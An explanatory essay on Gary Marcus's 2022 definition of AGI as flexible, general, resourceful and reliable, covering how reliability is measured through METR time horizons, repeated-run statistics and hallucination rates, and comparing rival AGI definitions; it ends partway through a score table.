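# Gary Marcus's definition of AGI as flexible, general, resourceful and reliable intelligence

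## What did Marcus write in 2022, and what do the words mean?

In May 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as any intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. For years he has argued that AI research relies too heavily on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data.

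AGI usually means AI with intelligence as broad as a human's, though its many definitions differ on which systems would count. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues observed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but it is still narrow because it does nothing else. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, gives a practical sign of narrowness in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), which is that a person generally has to reprogram the system before it performs well again after a small change in context or task. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. Its current use dates from around 2002, when Shane Legg, later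 a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested it to Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as a book title.

Most of the argument about AGI is now about large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3, is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Few people outside the field had used either kind when Marcus wrote, six months before ChatGPT came out.

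Researchers compare such systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without verbal instructions and scores how well it works out the goal and reaches it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Any such proof first requires a definition of AGI, and people who announce its arrival often don't give one. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition or a test.

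### The tweet, the prediction and the letter

Marcus posted his definition on Twitter on 25 May 2022, five days before the exchange with Elon Musk that made it known. So he did not write it as an answer to Musk, though most readers encountered it as one. The post's ID number, which Morris and colleagues cite, encodes the time it was posted. Marcus later misdated the post to May 2023 in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*.

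Musk, the head of Tesla, made his prediction on 30 May in a tweet to Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey. He wrote that the year 2029 felt pivotal and that "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022).

Marcus replied the next day in his newsletter with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), and offered a bet of $100,000. Four of his five points concern Musk's record as a forecaster and the difficulty of the problem. The fifth concerns the criteria for the bet. Marcus wrote that the term AGI was "pretty vague, and that's not good for either of us", since two people cannot bet on an event that each may describe differently afterwards. He therefore repeated the definition he had offered on Twitter, "a shorthand for any intelligence ... that is flexible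 and general ...". Because even this was too loose to settle a bet, he added five tasks.

The ellipsis is Marcus's own. Morris and colleagues quote the fuller version from the tweet, which has "(there might be many)" after the word "intelligence". Omitting the parenthesis changes none of the conditions, but it removes a hint that a machine could meet them without thinking as people do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes the shorter version in its table of definitions, and Marcus used it again, otherwise unaltered, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*.

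In a note to the letter, Marcus reported that Legg was happy with the definition. He later added that Goertzel had also agreed to it and that Peter Voss, who probably coined the term AGI independently, had no objection. Their responses are good evidence that the definition sounded reasonable in 2022 to people who had shaped the term, but weaker evidence that they all understood it the same way. By 2023, Marcus and Legg were disagreeing in public about the standard for AGI.

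### The four terms

Marcus has never defined the four terms one by one. He has since commented on two of them, but for the other two, readers have to rely on hints and other people's interpretations. The systems described below are hypothetical, because real systems that fall short on one of the four qualities tend to fall short on others too.

Marcus does not explain what he means by *flexible*. Morris and colleagues take it to imply that a system can learn new skills, and on that interpretation the word concerns change over time. Suppose an office system arrives with every clerical skill, improvises well and seldom errs, but cannot retain anything new. If the tax authority introduced a new form, the system would muddle through the first one and still be muddling through a year later, whereas a human clerk would have learned the form in a week. The system would be general, resourceful and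 reliable, but not flexible.

Marcus did explain *general*. In a 2023 post he called generality "the ability to cope with new things". Many people would have expected breadth, meaning competence at many kinds of task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include both ideas among eight notions of generality in machine learning: the variety of tasks a system handles, and its performance on tasks or data absent from its training. Marcus's definition is close to the second, but he also relies on the first. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* he imagines replacing every human job with a separate specialised system, and denies that the result would be general. Taken together, his remarks imply that general intelligence requires one system that works across many domains, including some that are new to it. A system that could only drive would fail this condition, even if it could learn the rules of any country,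 find its way around any blocked road and be as dependable as a careful human driver.

If generality means coping with new things and flexibility means learning new skills, the two words mean nearly the same thing, and Marcus may have intended no more than that. The pairing was conventional, and Goertzel had written of "generality, adaptability and flexibility" in 2014. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the emphasis on these qualities as widespread but not universal. It gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the exception, because he denies that matching human performance requires general intelligence. Reading "general" as breadth and "flexible" as learning would distinguish the two words, but this is an interpretation that Marcus has not endorsed.

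*Resourcefulness* is the least explained of the four. Marcus comes closest to defining it in the letter, where he remarks that people have many techniques for reasoning with incomplete information. In the same week he told VentureBeat (2022) that the hardest problems were getting machines to reason about the everyday world and to have common sense. A resourceful system is probably one that finds another way to the goal when the usual tool or fact is missing. A household robot that can do any chore, learns new ones from a demonstration and never breaks a plate would still lack resourcefulness if it found no whisk in the drawer and stopped to wait for its owner. Most people would use a fork. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) lists flexibility, generality and reliability as the core properties of general intelligence, and omits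 resourcefulness without comment.

*Reliability* concerns how consistently a system succeeds across repeated attempts and unfamiliar conditions, rather than whether it can succeed at all. In the 2023 post, Marcus explained that an AGI should do what people ask of it and decline what it cannot do, which requires it to know the difference. An assistant that can take on any subject, learn new ones and find ingenious routes to an answer would still be unreliable if it wrote nine sound biographies and invented a university degree in the tenth. Marcus pressed this quality hardest in 2022. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, complained of AI's shortcomings in "reliability, dependability, and coherence", and the letter attributed many of these problems to the long tail, the many situations that are each too rare for training data to cover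 well.

### How the conditions combine

The definition joins its conditions with "and" and "with", so a system has to meet all four. In symbols, a system *x* is an AGI if and only if

Flexible(*x*) and General(*x*) and Resourcefulness(*x*) ≥ *h*₁ and Reliability(*x*) ≥ *h*₂

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ stand for the human levels. The sign ≥ is a little stricter than Marcus's "comparable to", which would presumably forgive a small shortfall.

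Strength in one quality therefore cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a judge scores a system out of ten on each quality, with seven as a pass. A system that scores 10, 10, 10 and 4 averages 8.5, so it would meet a definition based on the average but fail Marcus's because of the 4. For the same reason, Marcus gives little weight to feats in a single field. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates the level of an intelligence from its generality. Musser's examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Both fail Marcus's definition, but on different conditions.

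The definition sets a human standard for resourcefulness and reliability but none for "flexible" and "general." Taken literally, it would accept any amount of flexibility, though nobody reads it that way. It needs a threshold because generality comes in degrees. Goertzel argues in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that unlimited generality is probably impossible for any system with realistic resources, so a definition can only require sufficient generality. The obvious fix is to apply the human standard to all four terms.

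*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to reading "general" as "about as general as we are" because human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, so matching it would not amount to general problem-solving ability in any formal sense. The objection is sound against anyone who wants a mathematical property, but Marcus wanted wording that two people could bet on. The phrase is serviceable for that purpose, provided both people agree on who "we" refers to.

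### What the wording leaves open

The sentence does not specify which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* also argues that "human level" has no fixed reference, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. How much this matters depends on the task. The choice of human hardly affects the verdict when the task is following the plot of a film, since almost any adult can do it. It matters a great deal when the task is turning a published proof into a form that a computer can check, which very few people can do. Marcus has since narrowed the choice somewhat. In 2023 he insisted that his standard was more ambitious than beating untrained people most of the time. Two years later he co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which names a well-educated adult as the point of comparison.

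The definition also doesn't specify which tasks. This matters most for reliability, because people are dependable at some tasks and very unreliable at others. A machine that made mistakes in long multiplication as often as a person does would meet the human standard as written. Yet Marcus wrote in 2023 that no AGI worthy of the name would fail at multi-digit arithmetic, since people expect a calculator to be right every time. That is stricter than the 2022 definition, which allows performance beyond the human level but doesn't require it.

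Marcus's definition also leaves open whether an AGI needs a body, though he evidently regarded physical skill as relevant, since one of the five tasks in the letter takes place in a kitchen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents both sides of the wider dispute. One side cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, as evidence that general intelligence doesn't require movement. A critic objects that no serious expert he knows of claims a human body is necessary. Hawking's case shows that a mind can remain general after losing movement, but not that a mind could become general without ever having been able to move.

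The definition does not mention or require consciousness. Gubrud likewise wrote in 1997 that such systems need not be conscious. The definition does not mention economic value either, so a system that met all four conditions would qualify even if it never earned any money.

The definition also names no mechanism. Marcus argues in the letter that deep learning alone will probably not produce AGI, but that is a forecast, and a system built from deep learning alone would still count if it met the four conditions. His later work with Quattrociocchi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. They maintain that behaviour alone cannot establish general intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same output. They cite pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, though nobody would conclude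 from this that the birds reason flexibly.

This is partly consistent with the 2022 wording. A judgement of reliability covers cases that nobody has tried yet, and knowing how a system works is one kind of evidence about those cases. The mechanism then helps to show whether a system meets the four conditions, without being a fifth condition. The 2026 essay goes further when it contrasts statistical approximation with "intelligence itself", and the 2022 definition does not support that contrast.

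## Why does the definition demand reliability, and how can it be measured?

Marcus has two arguments for demanding reliability. The long-tail argument, from the 2022 letter, is that a system can look dependable only because people mostly see it in ordinary situations. The calculator argument, from a 2023 post, is about what people need from a machine.

### Rare events and calculators

Current techniques handle everyday situations well, so observers conclude that the problem is nearly solved and overlook the long tail of unusual situations. Marcus uses driving as an example. In a 2016 interview that he quotes in the letter, he said driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they had not encountered before. He added a 2022 case in which a Tesla driving itself to its owner hit a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

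The argument works because events that are individually rare can be common taken together. Suppose the roads hold 1,000 kinds of odd event, each of which happens once per million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year will meet any particular kind about once in 67 years, but will meet an odd event of some kind about 15 times a year. A test drive of 100 kilometres will probably include no odd events.

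Marcus expects outliers to defeat methods that rely more on data than on reasoning, though he does not think the problem is unsolvable. More data could prove him wrong, since a billion kilometres of driving would contain each of those odd events about 1,000 times. His point about evidence doesn't depend on that forecast. *The Relativity of AGI* contains a formal version of it, a proof that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* makes this sound more alarming than it is, because replacing 1% of the tasks can lower an average success rate by at most one percentage point. The change matters only if the definition has a sharp cut-off or the new failures are very harmful, as they often are in driving.

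When Shane Legg proposed a standard based on typical human performance, Marcus replied that he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the best human at arithmetic. He expects the square-root key to give an accurate root and the accelerator to make the car go. A chatbot that writes a biography should likewise summarise what it knows and invent nothing.

Marcus's demand that a system decline what it cannot do matters because it reduces how much of the system's work people have to check. If a bookkeeping program gets ten sums in a hundred wrong without warning, the bookkeeper has to check all hundred, so the program saves her little work. If it flags those ten and gets the rest right, she only has to check the ten it flagged.

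### What an average score hides

Most benchmarks report an average, which can be the same for two very different systems. Suppose two office assistants each score 90%. The erratic one has a one-in-ten chance of failing at any task. The patchy one always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. If each assistant attempts one of those nine tasks eight times, the patchy one succeeds every time, while the erratic one has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of doing so.

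The erratic assistant's errors are easier to correct, though. If they are independent, an employer who runs it three times and takes the majority answer will be right about 97% of the time. Running the patchy assistant three times doesn't improve its accuracy, so it is the better choice only for an employer who knows which tasks not to give it.

Small error rates add up over long jobs. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Correcting mistakes also helps a lot, since a system that errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors finishes about 61% of the time.

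Researchers run each task repeatedly to distinguish systems that give inconsistent results on the same task from those that consistently succeed on some tasks and fail on others. They then report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all *k* do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 500 tasks run ten times each, criticizes many papers for giving only the average success rate, often from a single run. Readers can't work out the chance that all *k* attempts succeed from that average. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that raising the single-run success rate to the power *k* is correct only if the runs are independent. Across a set of tasks, this calculation also fails because some tasks are harder than others.

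The gap between the two figures can be large. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one attempt on 54% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 31%. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra showed no gap on the tasks where the right decision was to stop, so it got each of those tasks either right on all three attempts or wrong on all three.

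On software tasks, agents' results seem to vary more from task to task than between attempts at the same task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's data for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that all of a system's runs at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent, according to Zhao (2026) in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

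Failure on the same tasks each time is better for users than random failure, but only if someone can predict which tasks a system will fail. That makes Marcus's demand that a system detect its own limits more important than consistency.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and an AI agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. METR fits a curve to each system's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

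The new tasks were needed because the old ones had become too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Longer horizons are therefore some evidence of improving reliability.

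Still, nobody would call a colleague who fails half the time reliable. The simplest way to estimate a horizon at a higher success rate is the model in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life: an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a success rate *p*, the horizon is

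*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

With a 27-hour half-life, the model gives about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

These are predictions of a model, and measurements at 80% suggest that the horizons it predicts are too long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 15. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The model predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

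Hamilton (2026) tried a Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t* and *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when the extra parameter *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is lower. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

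METR's log-logistic curve, *S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *h* is the 50% horizon, fits the data about as well as the Weibull. The table applies all three curves to a 27-hour horizon. Its last two rows assume the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons as for GPT-5.

| Curve | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull | 4.9 hours | 3 minutes |
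| Log-logistic | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |

The last two curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. In the fits that Ord compares, the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and he calls them "deeply uncertain". Even the difference between 3 and 23 minutes may mean little, because Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

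METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent successes in a row.

Zhao challenges the explanation for the declining rate, because the overall failure rate can fall even if the rate for each kind of task stays constant. Suppose half of 100 runs are on easy tasks, where a tenth of the surviving runs fail each hour, and half are on hard tasks, where half fail. Then 30 runs fail in the first hour, 17 of the remaining 70 in the second, and about 10 of the remaining 53 in the third. The overall rate falls from 30% to 24% to 19% because the runs on hard tasks drop out sooner. Zhao shows that repeated runs can separate the two explanations under certain assumptions, and finds no evidence in METR's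 data that the rate within a task declines. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggest that either the rate rises or tasks get harder for AI faster than the time humans take on them would indicate. This does not lengthen the horizons in the table, which depend only on how success varies across tasks. But it removes a reason for optimism, because a declining rate within a task would have suggested that agents were recovering from their mistakes.

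METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges that some of the gap may come from requests nobody could have fulfilled. If more than a fifth of requests of every length are impossible, no system can reach 80% at any length.

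### Knowing when to decline

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though the firm did not run all the models at the same effort setting.

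Astra's 59% hallucination rate is its wrong answers as a share of the questions it either got wrong or declined, not as a share of all the answers it gave. Suppose that out of 100 questions one model answers 90 correctly and 6 wrongly and declines 4, while another answers 30 correctly and 7 wrongly and declines 63. Their hallucination rates are 60% and 10%, but the first model makes fewer false statements, and only 6% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 19% for the second.

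The rate measures the self-knowledge that Marcus asked for in 2023. Astra does badly by that standard because it guesses more often than it declines when it doesn't know the answer. Applying the 2022 definition would also require a human rate on the same questions, since people also guess when they don't know.

### Human error

An obvious objection to requiring reliability is that people are unreliable too. On METR's original tasks, people succeeded about 50% of the time when a task was an hour and a half long, as Ord reads the chart. They were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 110 minutes, so at face value a model had already matched skilled people on these tasks.

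METR's horizons even leave out some of this human failure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts to estimate how long a task takes. Including the failed attempts raises the AI horizons by 28–47%.

People may be more reliable than models on long tasks, but the evidence for this has another possible explanation. The human success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%, whereas a constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6%, and Hamilton's estimate of *k* for humans is 0.37, well below the models' values. However, the human curve pools people of different ability, and a mixture of strong and weak workers produces the same slow decline even if no individual becomes more dependable as the task goes on.

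A better reply is that METR's contractors came to each task with little context and instructions to finish quickly. People are much more dependable in a job they know, and an employer who replaces them with a machine gives up that reliability. This also partly answers the complaint that "human" names no single baseline, because the relevant human is whoever would otherwise do the work, in their usual conditions. The research organisation Epoch AI made roughly this comparison when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

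The calculator argument has a different weakness, because it sets a standard above the human level in the definition. Marcus's best defence is to compare the machine with a person who has the usual tools. An accountant with a calculator almost never gets a long multiplication wrong, and a biographer with a library seldom invents a degree for their subject, so an AGI that made either mistake would fall short of ordinary professional practice. This defence doesn't support requiring an AGI to know its own limits, because many competent people take on work they can't do. A rule that disqualified machines for this would disqualify those people too.

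There is still a good reason to want more reliability from a machine than from a person. When a clerk misunderstands a tax rule, her own clients suffer and a colleague may notice, whereas when a patchy system misunderstands it, every customer gets the same wrong answer and asking another copy won't help. But this is an argument about when to trust a machine with tax returns, and a system could be as reliable as the clerk and still not be reliable enough for that job.

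## How do rival definitions differ, and who moved the goalposts?

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often use different definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In 2023 Shane Legg, as Marcus quotes him, set the standard at "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published the same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that generality is enough. The table compares these definitions with Marcus's, Morris and colleagues' scale, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that Marcus co-signed.

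| Definition | Human baseline | Role of reliability | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus in 2022 | Humans, unspecified | Required at about the human level | One of his five tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Legg in 2023 | Typical human | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No fixed level | Flaws do not disqualify | Not required |
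| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Median skilled adult | Part of performance | Add to generality, but not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Avoiding hallucination earns 4% of the score | Excluded |

Much valuable work is manual, so it is unclear whether the definition in OpenAI's charter includes physical tasks. But OpenAI closed its robotics research in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that it did not mean to include them.

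### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, replace the single threshold with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles are based only on people who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults.

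The paper rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so the paper classes it as "Emerging AGI". No public system had then reached "Competent AGI", which the paper considers closest to many earlier definitions. On the same scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition belongs at Emerging and OpenAI's at Exceptional, so two people could agree on everything ChatGPT could do and still disagree about whether it was an AGI.

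The paper doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must pass, but suggests it is probably very high but below 100%. It also says an AGI should be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, which is close to Marcus's requirement that a system recognise its limits.

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues view Marcus's definition favourably, saying it captures both generality and performance, the latter through the word "reliability". But a system can perform well on average without being reliable. Suppose a translation program's average work is better than the median professional's, but it drops a clause from every twentieth contract. It would rank as Competent or better by average quality, yet no law firm would call it reliable. Morris and colleagues come closer to Marcus when they discuss Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, objecting that a model that can write code but is not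 reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

### GPT-4

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, in what became known as the "Sparks" paper. Marcus replied within days that hallucination, reliability and complex planning were unsolved (*Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*). He also asked whether a calculator might count as an early and incomplete AGI. The question is fair because nobody can refute a claim about an incomplete version without knowing which parts are missing. The paper also did not contradict his definition, since an incomplete AGI could lack the reliability he requires.

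Marcus's better objection was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was solving a new problem or repeating an answer from that data. The same problem affects any definition of AGI that includes generality in Marcus's sense, the ability to cope with new things.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the bolder claim that the most important parts of AGI had already arrived. They argued that the leading models were general in their topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and above all in their ability to take up a new task from instructions or a few examples. This last ability lets a model attempt any task that someone can describe, including tasks its designers didn't foresee. The models still invented citations and got sums wrong, but fixing every flaw, they said, would mean building a superintelligence. They compared the models to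 ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far more reliable.

ENIAC shows that people will call a machine the first of its kind even if it isn't dependable. The analogy is a weaker guide to AGI, because most definitions of AGI involve a comparison with human ability, which the term "general-purpose computer" does not imply.

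Marcus and Ernest Davis called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting" (*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, 2023). They wrote that current machines did not meet Marcus's 2022 definition, "especially" on reliability. The machines could not dependably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. They also asked Legg, who by their account agreed that his Google colleagues had lowered the bar.

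The bar was certainly lower than Marcus's, and its proponents set it after seeing what the models could do. But they moved the goalposts only if they had once accepted a higher bar, and in their essay they appeal only to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence". Agüera y Arcas thinks other people moved them. He told Musser in 2026 that many who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, and that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasons that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, denies that today's machines are general, and says a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading, which would exclude humans if it were a requirement for AGI.

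### Legg and Marcus

Marcus and Legg argued in 2023 over a smaller difference. Marcus called Legg's standard a subtle redefinition and compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Legg had already suggested that the sceptics were raising the standard, because some people now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it".

The texts support Marcus on reliability. Legg had approved the 2022 wording, which includes it, but his 2023 sentence leaves it out. The rest of that sentence appears to restate an old standard. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised a description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg co-wrote that account in the same year as the quarrel, so it is weak evidence of what he thought earlier. His 2023 version is also slightly more demanding, since it requires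 better than typical performance.

Marcus also misdescribed the standard he was attacking. He paraphrased it as "better than the average untrained human on many tasks", but Legg had written "virtually all". A system that beat the typical person at 60 tasks out of 100 would satisfy the paraphrase but fall far short of Legg's standard.

Legg's countercharge is also partly right, because in his calculator argument Marcus set a higher standard than the definition he was defending. Marcus could answer that two of his five tasks had been beyond ordinary untrained people from the start, so his high standard predated the success of language models.

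The differences between these definitions did not affect whether the systems of the time counted as AGI. Arguing against Legg, Marcus listed things he doubted machines could do, such as handling unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film, summarising without making things up and learning a game from its rules. Typical people can do all of these things, so if Marcus was right, the machines did not meet Legg's standard either. Legg said only that AGI was "not too far off".

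Legg's position is also less clear than the quarrel suggests. The Competent level in the paper he co-wrote compares systems with skilled adults, so it includes specialist work such as programming, while his sentence covers only what people can typically do. But his sentence is stricter about how many tasks a system must be able to do, requiring virtually all rather than most.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, and its most enthusiastic admirers thought it was AGI or close to it. Marcus replied that the demonstration covered only mathematics, coding and puzzles, and that he had seen no evidence that o3 worked reliably in open-ended domains (*o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025*). François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles on which o3 had scored highly, did not think it was AGI either, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Marcus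 said he stood by his 2022 criteria and predicted that people would announce AGI in 2025 without defining it.

When OpenAI released o3 in April, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that he knew AGI when he saw it. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he conceded that simple questions could trick o3 and said he didn't mind if others didn't call it AGI. He cared that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics.

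Marcus accused Cowen of lowering the standard for AGI to wherever he liked and of failing to explain why o3 met it when earlier models had not (*OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*). Both complaints are fair, because nobody can check a standard that its author won't state. Marcus's evidence fits less well with his own 2022 definition, which calls for a comparison with people. He cited a test in which o3 got about 87% of a set of additions right and compared this with the many programs that would score 100%, but he gave no human score.

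In the same post, he gave the "classic" definition as, roughly, AI that can do anything cognitive a human can. This definition leaves out reliability, which Legg had also left out two years earlier.

Marcus also cited Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, as having acknowledged that o3 was not really AGI, but Mollick was less definite. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote, "Given the definitional problems, I really don't know". He proposed the name "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes a human expert to find out where they can be used. Such a system counts as AGI under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but not under Marcus's, however well it performs in its strongest areas.

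Another charge against Marcus is that he replaces his examples whenever a model overtakes them. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that in 2020 he published problems that GPT-2 failed, most of which GPT-3 later solved, and then listed 15 that GPT-3 failed, most of which GPT-4 solved. But he can change his examples without changing his standard, because any task that people can typically do and a system cannot shows that the system falls short of people, and nobody can list all such tasks in advance. The record is stronger evidence against his forecasting. He concluded from the GPT-2 problems that it was time to invest in different approaches, and later models in the same series then solved most of those problems.

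### Ten abilities and one score

In October 2025 Marcus co-authored a quantitative definition of AGI with Hendrycks and others. It requires an AGI to think at least as broadly and as well as a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on human cognitive tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a score of 100 counts as AGI.

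| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

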